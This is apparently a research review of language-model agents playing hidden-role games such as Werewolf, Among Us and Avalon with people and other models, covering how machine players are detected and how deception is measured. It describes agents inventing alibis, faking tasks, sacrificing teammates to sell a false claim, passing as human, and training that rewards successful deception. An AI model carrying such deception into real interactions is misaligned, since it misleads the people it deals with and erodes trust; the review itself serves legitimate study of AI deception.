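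All three research teams slowed their agents' replies, which made timing a weaker cue.

None of these cues shows which side a machine is on. A model that writes long, well-spelled messages will probably do so whether it is a bystander or a killer. Since the Mafia groups tended to vote out whoever talked most, an agent that talked as much as TuringHotel's would probably attract votes in either role.

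In a Turing test, the machine deceives people by claiming to be human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Jackie's prompt, by contrast, describes it as "a bot player" and asks it to match the others' style but not to claim to be human. An innocent agent with that prompt could avoid being identified as a machine without trying to mislead anyone.

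### Machines as judges

Software may detect differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. A judge reads both conversations in a pair and picks the one with the human witness, so guessing scores 50%. The original interrogators were right on 55% of these pairs, even though they could choose their own questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored 89%.

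GPTZero relies on how probable the words in a text are. Language models tend to produce text to which other language models assign a high probability, while human writing is less predictable. Telling a model to write like a bored student apparently doesn't hide this, because GPTZero did about as well against witnesses with a persona as against those without. The persona was much more effective against the other judges.

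| Judge | Witness without persona | Witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59% with ELIZA, presumably because ELIZA's canned replies don't have the statistical pattern of a language model's text, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

Hager and colleagues warn that the best judges were released after the models they were judging, so the judges' training data may have included text from those models. Newer models might be harder for them to detect. Some language models were also poor judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-3.5 both scored below 50%, and the small models in TuringHotel were only 46.9% accurate because they labelled too many machines as human.

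Training may explain much of why software detects AI better than people do. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,916 human judges with 10 automated ones on conversations, image captions and other tasks. The automated judges did better overall, but most of them had been trained on labelled examples, unlike the people. People, who mostly read fixed transcripts, identified only 47% of the AI conversations as AI. When judges could question a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, they told the two apart every time, but they did not always succeed against Llama-3-70B with its safeguards disabled.

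GPTZero would be harder to use in a mixed group than these scores suggest. Its accuracy was 89% when it compared two conversations, exactly one of which contained a machine, but 77% when it had to label each witness separately, as it would in a group with an unknown number of machines. It would also have very little text to analyze. At the average rates in Eckhaus and colleagues' games, a person writes about 19 words in a daytime discussion and the agent about 46, so the group would have to vote before the detector had seen a full paragraph from anyone.

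## How are strategic communication and deception measured?

Even when a study assigns roles, researchers must still decide which messages in a mixed group were meant to mislead and whether they did mislead anyone. They decide this in such different ways that two studies reporting a "deception rate" may have counted different things.

In an invented example from Among Us, Red is the impostor and has just killed a crewmate in the electrical room. At the meeting, Red says, "I was definitely in the medical bay the whole time." The table shows how to code this alibi under each kind of measure, and how to code the same sentence from an innocent player who really was in the medical bay.

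| Measure | Red, who is lying | An innocent player |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Gets two of five votes and survives | Could be the same |
| Others' beliefs | Suspicion falls from 40% to 25%, away from the truth | The same fall is towards the truth |
| Check against the game record | False | True |
| Speech act | Assertion | Assertion |
| Type of deception | Falsification | None |
| Word count | One word of certainty in ten | One word of certainty in ten |
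| Human rating of over-explaining, 0 to 3 | Probably 0 | Probably 0 |
| Speaker's own label | Fabrication, if candid | Honest |
| Other players' labels | Some say deceptive | Some say deceptive |
| Role label | Deceptive | Honest |

The speech act, word count and human rating are the same in both columns because they are based only on the wording. They can separate liars from honest players only across many messages, and only if the two groups talk differently on average.

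### Votes, wins and beliefs

Wins, survival and votes are easy to record, but they depend on much more than talk. *Lies We Can See*, a study of agents in a Minecraft version of Among Us, reports 192 games in which the agents' setup varied. Crewmates won 105 games, 98 of them by finishing tasks rather than voting out the impostors, so the win rate is weak evidence of who was good at lying.

Votes reflect the conversation more directly, but a player who receives more votes hasn't always failed to deceive the group. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester to the game, and the villagers lose if they exile the Jester. A Jester who attracts votes by looking guilty has therefore deceived the group successfully.

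A more direct approach is to measure what the listeners believe. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, studied conversations between two model agents, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. After each of the seller's remarks, another model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house. One existing measure, deceptive regret, averages how far the beliefs move with each remark. It gives Red's alibi a score of 0.15, but would give the same score to a confession that raised suspicion from 40% to 55%.

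Abdulhai and colleagues proposed belief misalignment, which measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth. For example, if Red is the impostor, the correct level of suspicion is 100%, so an alibi that lowers the listener's suspicion of Red from 40% to 25% widens the gap from 60 points to 75. The team found that this measure matched human judgements of deception better than deceptive regret or a model's verdicts on single remarks did.

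Their buyer was a naive listener who was not prompted to expect deception, whereas everyone in a hidden-role game expects it. In a mixed group, researchers could ask the human players how much they suspect each player before and after the discussion, although the question might make them more suspicious. Belief misalignment also can't distinguish deception from error, because a crewmate who honestly misremembers where Red was can mislead the group just as badly.

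### Speech acts and interpersonal deception theory

Many researchers code the speech itself. Speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed, treats speaking as a way of doing things and sorts utterances into five kinds.

- A representative commits the speaker to something being true, as in "I saw Red in Storage right before the report."
- A directive tries to get somebody to act, as in "Let's all check Electrical next."
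- A commissive commits the speaker to a future action, such as finishing its tasks after the meeting.
- An expressive conveys a state of mind, such as regret at not noticing the body.
- A declaration makes something so by saying it, as when the host of a game declares a player ejected.

The communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon published interpersonal deception theory in 1996. They treat deception as an exchange in which the deceiver reacts to the listener, so a liar who senses suspicion may change tactics mid-conversation. The distinction between falsification, concealment and equivocation comes from this theory. Red's alibi is a falsification in this theory and a representative in the first theory.

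Milkowski and Weninger applied both theories to their 1,100 games between Llama 3.2 agents. They ran 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players and different numbers of impostors. At each meeting, every survivor had three turns to speak before the vote. Google's Gemini then labelled the utterances.

About 98% of the utterances were directives. Impostors used representatives slightly more often than crewmates did (1.7% versus 0.5%), which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to denials and explanations. Of the utterances that Gemini coded for deception, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% concealment. The other 6% were missing or impossible to interpret.

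Games with more ejections also had more equivocation (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger conclude that impostors become vaguer as suspicion grows. No type of deception predicted who won, nor did the amount of talk. Crews did better when they ejected more players and when they faced fewer impostors.

The link between equivocation and ejections may only reflect the length of the games. Each meeting can eject at most one player, so a game with three ejections has had at least three meetings. An impostor that survives three meetings has had nine turns to speak, compared with three in a game with a single meeting. If it is equally vague throughout, it will produce three times as many vague statements. Dividing the count by the number of turns would show whether impostors become vaguer under pressure.

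### How reliable is the coding?

To check the speech act labels, Milkowski and Weninger had two people label 50 utterances. The two agreed on 72%, and Gemini agreed with people just as often. This rate is hard to reconcile with a set of utterances that is 98% directives, because two coders who each call 98% of utterances directives can disagree on at most 4%. The two people must have found many more representatives, commissives or expressives than Gemini reported.

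Gemini's labels also varied when Milkowski and Weninger ran it three times on all 34,882 utterances. The three labels were identical for only 40.9% of them. If each run had labeled 98% of the utterances as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%. Perhaps the 98% comes from taking the majority label for each utterance, though they don't say so. In that case, the average run labeled no more than about 80% of the utterances as directives.

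The deception labels were more stable. All three runs agreed on 87.2% of utterances, and Gemini matched human judgements 86% of the time on a sample of 50. The two people agreed with each other on 73%. Agreement, like detection, has a chance level, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who labelled at random in Gemini's proportions would agree about 84% of the time, because they would label nearly everything as equivocation. The human coders agreed only 73% of the time, so they probably saw less equivocation than Gemini did.

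The categories may have inflated the figure. Milkowski and Weninger include falsification, concealment, equivocation and missing text, but no category for honest remarks, so a harmless suggestion to check the electrical room could have been labelled equivocation. Their results by role also suggest this, since equivocation dominates among crewmates as well as impostors.

Vague speech may also reflect a weak model rather than an intention to mislead. To invent Red's alibi, an agent has to remember where it was and name a place where nobody would have seen it. A model that loses track of the game will be vague whether it is innocent or guilty, and the Llama 3.2 family, from 2024, includes some very small models. Milkowski and Weninger suggest another cause, that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but not evasive answers. Their data can't separate the two explanations because every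 agent ran on Llama 3.2.

### Deception without words

Red could also mislead the others before the meeting by standing at a console and pretending to work. *Lies We Can See* codes such behaviour as well as speech. Its eight agents, two of them impostors, moved around a three-dimensional world and received images of what was in front of them. They also received text giving the other players' last known positions, because impostors who relied on their own view made no kills in ten games.

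Two of the study's authors identified 23 types of deception in 48 game logs. The non-verbal ones include pretending to do a task, following a victim before a kill, striking only when nobody is watching, and fleeing afterwards. The verbal ones include inventing an alibi, accusing somebody else, and claiming to have seen something that never happened. The two authors' labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled the games at scale. The paper reports an agreement of 0.709 between the model and people, but calls this figure a kappa in one place and a rank correlation in another.

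In the 192 games mentioned earlier, the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B. The most common deception was faking a task, with 2,194 cases, compared with 692 invented alibis. About 92% of the verbal deceptions were falsifications and 1.4% were equivocations, almost the reverse of what Milkowski and Weninger found.

Part of this reversal comes from the coding scheme, which has eight types of falsification but only two of equivocation, and classifies hedged speech as concealment. Counting hedged speech as equivocation would raise equivocation's share only to about 8%, so the scheme can't explain most of the gap. The two studies also used different models, and half of the impostor set-ups had prompts with worked examples of deceptive tactics. Neither study is a good guide to how language models in general tend to mislead.

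The study concludes that non-verbal deception contributed more to winning than talk did. Killing unseen and fleeing afterwards correlated with impostor wins at 0.43 and 0.41, while inventing an alibi had almost no correlation (−0.02). But impostors win by killing, and each kill gives them another chance to do both, so the higher correlations may partly reflect the number of kills. The share of kills that nobody witnessed would be a better measure of skill at concealment.

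The evidence on whether faking tasks helps impostors is mixed. In a separate comparison of six models, the three best impostors faked about 12.6 tasks per game and the three worst faked 1.9. In the 192 games, however, faking more tasks was associated with slightly fewer wins. The difference between models may reflect general competence, and according to the study, some of the behaviour coded as deception may just be good play.

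### Counting words and rating speeches

Word counts don't require a coder's judgement, but they can easily reflect something other than deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf. The 12 models in these games included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Each game had 12 players, several of them with special powers. A seer, for example, will talk about the players it has inspected. Comparing all the wolves with everyone else would therefore mix the effect of being a wolf with the effect of having different things to talk about. This second effect can be large. Cui and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, even though none of those players was a wolf.

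They therefore focused on comparing 1,394 speeches from ordinary wolves with 1,791 from ordinary villagers. This comparison is fairer but still imperfect, because wolves know who their teammates are and sometimes falsely claim a special role.

The score for each word category is roughly the number of matches per 100 words. After adjusting for the model and the length of the speech, Cui and colleagues found that wolves scored 0.074 higher on certainty and 0.072 higher on uncertainty. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny, at less than one extra match per 1,000 words.

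Wolves could sound both more certain and more uncertain because the two scores are counted separately. A player can call one person "definitely" a wolf and another "perhaps" innocent in the same speech. The results are also averages, so some speeches may have been more certain and others less. A wolf has reasons for both, since it needs to press accusations against innocent players and stay vague about its teammates, but Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation.

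One experiment tested whether a prompt could change the wording of speeches. Six models each wrote speeches for 200 moments from the games, with the same public transcript every time. The models used more words of certainty when the prompt described them as a wolf trying to talk like a villager than when it described them as a villager. But the prompt changed both the role and the goal, so either could have caused the difference.

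Wolves also scored 0.139 higher on a list of 13 intensifying expressions intended to measure emotion, but nearly all of the difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the difference fell to 0.002. One wolf used the word to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, calling two matching reports "too much of a coincidence". A villager used it to call a vote too absurd.

Human ratings measured something quite different from word counts. Three people rated 392 speeches from 0 to 3 without knowing the speakers' roles, and their emotion scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with the word count. They rated wolves higher on over-explaining (by 0.42 points), presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and emotion (0.19). Wolves also used more words of certainty, but counting those words doesn't show whether a confident claim has any evidence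 behind it, and the raters found no clear difference in unsupported confidence.

The raters agreed closely, which shows that they understood the scale in the same way. Their agreement doesn't establish that over-explaining is a sign of lying, since an innocent player who is accused may over-explain too. Cui and colleagues also chose most of the scales because earlier ratings by language models had separated wolves from villagers, so the results need confirming on new games.

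Finally, five language models tried to identify the speaker's role from a single speech. The test had 240 speeches by wolves and 240 by villagers, so guessing would score 50%. To help them, the prompt named the model that had written the speech and gave four labelled examples of its writing from other games, two as a wolf and two as a villager. The judges' accuracy ranged from 60.8% for gpt-oss-120b to 70.2% for GLM-5.3-flash. Without the examples, accuracy ranged from 52.9% to 60.8%. Even with the examples, gpt-oss-120b recognised only 41% of the wolves.

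### A killer's message is not necessarily a lie

Cui and colleagues did not check whether any speech was true. A judge that correctly identifies a wolf may have relied on a true statement, so its score measures role detection rather than lie detection.

In games between people, a player's role can be a poor guide to whether a particular message is deceptive. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) used 2,384 individually labelled messages from 20 human games of Avalon, and only 18% were labelled deceptive. Good players also lie in Avalon, because Merlin has to stay hidden. Clay and colleagues say they struggled to label the messages accurately.

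Labels for individual messages are scarce, so researchers often label messages by the speaker's role instead. To train some of their detectors, Clay and colleagues used transcripts of the game Mafia and marked everything a mafia member said as deceptive, even greetings.

Checking statements against the game record is more precise. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to videos of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short, single-night version of the game. The researchers recorded what each player did during the night, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label every statement as true, false or neutral, based on what the speaker knew at that moment. On a sample of 5% of the data, its labels matched human labels 87.8% of the time.

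Most of the talk was neutral, because questions, guesses and opinions have no definite truth value. At most about 5% of statements were false in the set of videos with mainly novice players, and at most about 11% in the set with more experienced players. When players announced their role, 77% of the novices' claims and 71% of the experienced players' claims were true.

Opinions can mislead too, but under Kang and colleagues' rules, "I think Paul is suspicious" counts as neutral even when a werewolf says it knowing that Paul is innocent.

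*Telling FIBS* (2026) separates role from falsehood by collecting equal numbers of statements with and without falsehoods from both the deceptive and honest sides in Werewolf games between models. It includes 1,673 statements from the deceptive side in which a model judge found nothing false. To get as many falsehoods from the honest side, the researchers had to instruct agents in those roles to make specific false claims. The equal numbers are useful for testing detectors, but they don't show how often each combination of role and falsehood occurs in play.

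### Asking the players

Researchers can also ask the speaker whether a statement was deceptive. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) does this in games of Werewolf between eight model agents. After every statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or as one of four kinds of deception: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. Every other player also judges the statement and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

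The software combines these scores over time:

new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × previous suspicion.

If an observer's suspicion of Red was 0.4 and the observer rates the alibi 0.8, the suspicion score rises to 0.68. After three more statements, the earlier suspicion accounts for less than 3% of the score.

The reported results conflict. The abstract reports that werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns, out of 7,320 statements by all players. The results section analyses 324 statements. In its table, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%) and villagers labelled 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%), so the label barely separates the two roles. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers, who had no secret role to protect, were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. If so, the label covers far more than most people would call deception.

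Agarwal and colleagues also use these self-labels to score the agents' judgements of other players. They report that 71% to 73% of accusations were correct, but speakers had labelled most statements deceptive. According to the counts in the paper, an observer who called every statement deceptive would be right 72% of the time, while the agents were right only 57% of the time. The agents caught 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive and wrongly accused 44% of the honest ones, which is only slightly better than guessing.

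Suspicion doesn't identify the werewolves very well either. The doctor and the seer, both on the good side, drew more suspicion on average than the werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is because the doctor and seer often withhold information. Other players' labels are therefore better evidence of whom the group distrusts than of who the werewolves are.

### What carries over to mixed groups

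Researchers can use wins, survival, votes and suspicion ratings for both people and agents. They can also check players' statements against the game record in games that produce checkable facts, such as Among Us. Coders and human raters can code or rate the public transcript, ideally without knowing which players are machines, although the writing style may reveal this.

Counting words requires much more text than people usually supply. A difference of 0.074 per 100 words is one extra match in about 1,350 words. The average in Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games was 19 words per daytime discussion, so a person would need about 70 discussions to write that much. To use Cui and colleagues' judges, researchers would need labelled messages from each person's earlier games.

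Measures that use an agent's private reasoning can't be applied to people, who leave no written record of theirs. In the Minecraft study, impostor agents wrote a private line explaining the purpose of many of their actions, which helped the judge distinguish stalking a victim from walking in the same direction. If researchers used these notes for the agents but judged people only by their visible behaviour, they would find more deception among the agents even if both deceived equally often. A fair comparison would label everyone from the public record and analyse the agents' notes separately.

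People can label their own messages, as players of Diplomacy have done. But asking for a label after every message would interrupt a fast group chat and might remind players to be careful about what they say. Asking after the game avoids both problems, but a player who knows the result may remember a careless remark as a clever bluff.

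## What happens when models and people play hidden-role games together?

Most studies of mixed groups report who won. An agent's overall win rate combines games it won as a werewolf, in which someone on its side misled the human players, with games it won as a villager, in which its side caught the liars.

### One machine among six people

Xu and colleagues ran the largest set of these games in 2023, with 160 people and agents built on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each game had seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor who can protect one player a night, and three ordinary villagers.

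The study compared two agents. The prompted agent worked out the other players' likely roles and then took whatever action the model produced. The trained agent produced several options at each step and chose among them using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Twenty people each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. The other 140 people formed 20 teams of seven, and an agent took one person's seat in two-thirds of their games.

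The table shows how often the seventh player's side won. Each figure covers 100 games.

| Seventh player | As werewolf with six people | As villager with six people | As werewolf with six agents | As villager with six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 54% | 29% | 61% | 25% |
| Trained agent | 67% | 36% | 70% | 30% |
| Person | 66% | 38% | 67% | 28% |

The trained agent did about as well as a person in both roles, but 100 games are too few to show that the two are equally good. When each played as a werewolf with six people, their win rates differed by one point, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The all-human games show how much results vary by chance. Werewolves won 66% of them when the seventh player was a werewolf and 62% when the seventh player was a villager, although the only difference was which player was counted as the seventh. Across both sets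 of games, all-human werewolf pairs won 64% of the time.

The prompted agent won 42% of its games with six people, and the trained agent won 52%. With 200 games per agent, this is about the smallest gap that can be distinguished from luck. Players knew which participant was the machine in both cases, so a general distrust of machines can't explain the gap.

The werewolf figures also don't isolate the agent's own lying, because an agent playing werewolf among six people always had a human partner, who may have done most of the persuading.

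### How training changed the choice of statements

Reinforcement learning trained a small separate network to pick one of three candidate statements written by gpt-3.5-turbo, each meant to follow a different strategy. It did not teach gpt-3.5-turbo to write better lies. In one example, the model, playing a werewolf, had identified player 1 as the probable seer. It could claim to be the seer and accuse player 1, cast doubt on players 2 and 3, or say it would rather listen for now. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, also separated choosing from writing, but it chose from a fixed list of moves.

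The network earned 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat. Its votes and night-time moves could change its score by a few more points. The reward did not depend on whether a statement was true.

To test how much the choice of statements mattered, Xu and colleagues let the network choose votes and night-time moves but had the model produce only one statement, so the network had none to choose between. Against the full agents, this lowered the win rate from 70% to 66% for werewolves and from 30% to 28% for villagers. Removing the network lowered the rates to 61% and 22%. They suggest that werewolves gain more from choosing their words because villagers can simply be honest. That makes sense, but the reported errors are 3 to 5 points, so the effect of choosing statements could be due to chance. The opponents were also agents, so the test doesn't show which statements work on people.

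Having several candidates also helped the agents avoid blunders. Werewolf agents sometimes gave themselves away because the model reasoned as a werewolf and spoke as a villager in the same response, and mixed up the two. Another agent claimed to be the doctor one day, then said the next day that it had no information from the night.

At their best, the agents timed their bluffs well. One werewolf spoke last on a day when nobody had claimed to be the seer. It claimed the role and accused an innocent player when nobody had a turn left to contradict it.

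### Three machines against six experts

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself. Their agent, MaKTO, uses the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model first learned to imitate seventeen experienced Werewolf players, who supplied 331 games with notes on the reasoning behind each action, speech and vote.

The model then played alongside various other models, and the researchers sorted its moves into good and bad ones. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), can learn from single labelled moves, whereas many similar methods need pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. A speech counted as bad if the group then voted out the speaker, which directly rewards werewolves for successful deception. GPT-4o also checked speeches for contradictions with the events of the game.

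Ye and colleagues tested MaKTO against 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. Each game had nine players, three of them werewolves, and MaKTO controlled every player on one side. It won 7 of 10 games as the werewolves and 5 of 10 as the villagers, which gives the reported win rate of 60%.

The calculation is correct, but it rests on only 20 games. Each side played both roles equally often, so two equally good sides would each expect to win 10. Even then, a result at least as lopsided as MaKTO's 12–8 win would happen by chance about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for MaKTO's win rate runs from 36% to 81%, so "on a par with experts" is plausible but unproven.

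Another 30 games mixed people and several kinds of agent at random. MaKTO won 61.8%, with a stated margin of 8.3 points, while the people averaged 54%. These numbers fit 21 wins in 34 appearances, since

√(0.618 × 0.382 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.083.

Presumably MaKTO sometimes filled more than one seat in a game. On this reading, the margin is one standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 78%, which includes the human average.

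### Could the experts spot MaKTO?

In both sets of games, each person judged whether every other player was human or a machine. Ye and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 48.9% for MaKTO. They describe this as below chance and say that MaKTO passed a specialised Turing test.

This figure appears to be the share of judgements about MaKTO that correctly called it a machine. If so, it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts also called humans machines. If they did so 49% of the time, they were guessing, but if they did so 20% of the time, they were quite good at telling the difference.

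The comparison between agents is more informative because the same people judged all of them. They recognised GPT-4o 76.6% of the time, and a version of MaKTO that had learned to imitate experts but had not had the later training 53.0% of the time. Imitation therefore seems to account for most of MaKTO's ability to pass as human.

Passing as human is different from playing well. A fourth agent, which combined a language model with a separately trained strategy, won 55% of its games against other models, the same as the imitation-only agent, but people recognised it as a machine 76.1% of the time.

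Ye and colleagues say that the players had no prior knowledge that machines were present, but that can only have been true at the start. The 14 people played more than ten games each on average, and they would have learned to expect machines when they were asked to pick them out.

Recognizing the machines was especially important in the 20 games against experts, because they were all on the same side. A villager who found the three machines among the nine players would have found all the werewolves.

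### When people are the liars

Win rates are a weak measure of how well a machine catches human liars, because they also depend on its teammates. Ye and colleagues tested this skill more directly, using 51 expert games they had kept out of the training data. They took 484 votes by players on the good side and asked each model how it would have voted.

| Voter | Votes for a werewolf |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 76.7% |
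| MaKTO | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, before training | 66.5% |

With three werewolves among the other eight players, a random vote on the first day would be right 37.5% of the time. The untrained model did much better than that, and training added only about seven points. The three-point gap between MaKTO and the experts is too small to distinguish from chance with this many votes.

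MaKTO may have had an advantage because the test games came from the same collection of expert play as its training data. It also only had to read the games, whereas in a live game it would have had to survive long enough to vote and persuade others to vote the same way.

In live games, good agents nonetheless appear to be roughly as useful as people in catching human liars, though only the 2023 study has a large all-human comparison. In that study, villagers won 36% of the time with Xu and colleagues' trained agent on their side, the same as in the pooled all-human games. MaKTO won half of its ten games against expert werewolves, and Rahimirad and colleagues' agent GRAIL won 67% of its Avalon games against people.

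### Sharing the evil side with a machine

In Avalon, human liars seem to have done worse when they worked with a machine. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, randomly assigned participants to games with different numbers of agents on the evil team. Teams with agents did far worse than all-human teams, and teams of one person and one agent did worst. The abstract doesn't give the win rates, the number of games, the model or an explanation, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

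Surprisingly, the mixed pair did worse than the two agents, which suggests that the person and the agent had trouble working together. If agents were simply bad at lying, two of them should do worse than one paired with a person.

This could happen in Avalon when both evil players are on a mission and need exactly one failure card. If both play one, the group learns that two members of the team are evil, and if neither does, the mission succeeds. They can't openly discuss who should play the card, so they need a shared habit.

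*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) provides some indirect support. In a cooperative game where partners exchanged descriptions, LLMs and people did not learn to form conventions with each other. Prompting GPT-5 to describe things more as people do made its turns with people shorter and more accurate, but participants still rated human partners higher on every question afterwards. The game involved no lying, and no study has tested whether the same problem causes evil teams to fail in Avalon.

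Mixed pairs can do well. In the 2023 Werewolf games, a person paired with the trained agent won 67% of the time as werewolves, compared with 64% for two people and 54% for a person paired with the prompted agent. Werewolves can coordinate more easily because they choose their victim privately at night.

Mixed pairs did better still in a study from August 2026. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) put one person in a game of Werewolf with seven agents. When the person was a werewolf, their partner and all six opponents were agents. These mixed pairs won 8 of 10 games, while pairs of agents won 9 of 20 comparable games without people. The difference could be luck (p ≈ 0.12), but including a person did not greatly hurt the werewolves' chances.

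These pairs had to fool only machines, whereas the evil teams at Princeton apparently had to fool people. People may notice odd behaviour that other agents miss.

### Why do the results conflict?

Training for the game is the explanation with the clearest support. Xu and colleagues used the same language model for both agents, and the trained one did better in every column of the table. The variety of opponents in training seems to matter too. A smaller version of MaKTO trained only against itself beat GPT-4o in 44% of games, while one trained with varied opponents won 63%. Agents in a human group face players unlike any they have trained with, so an agent with narrow experience could fail badly.

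The skill of the human players doesn't explain the pattern well. Xu and colleagues required only that participants be adults and fluent in English. Ye and colleagues recruited experts, which should have made their agent look worse, yet it won 60% of its games. Experts may be easier for an agent to imitate than beginners because they follow established conventions, which may make them more predictable.

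Language could contribute to this. MaKTO's games were apparently in Chinese, and people who play Werewolf in Chinese use a lot of slang. For example, a "Goldwater" is a player whom the seer has checked and found innocent. An agent that has learned such terms can sound like an experienced player while saying fairly standard things. But none of these studies ran the same agent in two languages, so the effect of language is unknown.

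An agent can still do well when people know it is a machine. In the 2023 study, the trained agent played about as well as people who knew what it was. Roles were assigned at random, so knowing which player was the machine didn't help anyone work out who was a werewolf.

Results may differ when machines are undisclosed, because players can mistake a machine's oddness for guilt. How often players notice that oddness depends on the model's prompt, as it did in the Turing tests. In the GPT-5 study, 12% of participants believed their partner was human when the model used the default prompt, compared with 59% when it used the more humanlike one. Among participants with human partners, 84% believed this. With a different prompt, the same model might have produced quite different results at Princeton.

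### Games between models

Studies without human players can't settle these questions, but they include newer models and many more games. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 in the game Secret Hitler.

In five-player Secret Hitler, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the remaining two. A fascist who enacts a fascist policy can therefore blame the draw. The fascist side wins if six fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected chancellor after three have been enacted.

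Bauer concludes that the models fail to sustain deception. They often revealed hidden information. Adding step-by-step reasoning and a memory of earlier decisions didn't help, and it lowered win rates in the fascist roles by as much as 23.2%.

The win rates are more mixed. As the ordinary fascist, the models won between 24% and 59% of games, compared with 58% for people in separate all-human games. As Hitler, they won between 80% and 97%, compared with 55% for people. Bauer argues that the models do better as Hitler because that role mainly requires seeming agreeable, which language models have learned to do very well, whereas the fascist has to actively manipulate others.

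The choice of opponents may also explain the results. Each model played with four bots that decided whom to trust using a reputation score, which depended on events such as the policies a player enacted. A language model wrote the bots' messages but apparently did not make their decisions. An agent could therefore win their trust by enacting the right policies, whatever it said, so a 97% win rate as Hitler is poor evidence that it could deceive people through conversation.

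The games were roughly 40% shorter than human ones. Bauer also takes this as a sign that deception broke down, but a game ends early too when the group elects Hitler, a complete success for the deceivers.

More recent models can keep up a lie together, at least against other models. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special role. One model controlled the whole evil team and another the whole good team. The evil team wins if its leader, the Demon, survives long enough.

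In one game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role with information about who is evil. One of its teammates privately called itself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the group executed the teammate. A good player then used a genuine power to confirm that the dead player had been evil. This finding supported the Demon's false claim, and the evil team won.

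Xu and colleagues' 2023 agents could also sacrifice a teammate. For example, one werewolf voted against a partner whom the seer had already accused. Astra's team planned its sacrifice in advance and used it to make a false story believable.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against the older Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution would make the evil team win immediately. The group was about to execute the Demon, and an evil player had a secret power to take the Demon's place. She urged the group to go ahead and proposed executing the Saint next if the game continued. The Saint thought this was fair and agreed.

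Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they don't show how often such plans occur or succeed. The overall ratings don't show this either, because they combine results from both sides. Astra's lead of about 430 points over Opus 4.6 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them, but some of that lead may come from catching liars. Each evil team also consisted of copies of one model, so none of them had to coordinate with a person.

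No published mixed-group study appears to have used Astra, Opus 5.5 or another of the strongest 2026 models, unless the Princeton thesis did. He et al. come closest, because their agents included Gemini 3.5 and DeepSeek V4. But the werewolves in one game they print ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and the scores from the matching model-only games suggest the same pair. The side that included a person beat these werewolves in 7 of 10 games.

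The conversation in that game was also unlike a natural group chat. On the first day, four of the seven agents opened with the same sentence, "I will first look at speeches and votes rather than locking in a judgment," and the other three shared a different opening. The prompts asked each agent only for a suspect and a reason, so the software probably supplied the openings, and a person had little chance to find out how well the newer models can lie.

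## Can people tell when a machine is lying to them?

Most of what psychologists know about lie detection comes from experiments in which both the liar and the judge are human. In the game Werewolf, a villager who votes for a werewolf has identified that player's role, but may not have recognised any of the player's lies.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were correct about 54% of the time. Usually half of the messages were lies, so guessing would score 50%.

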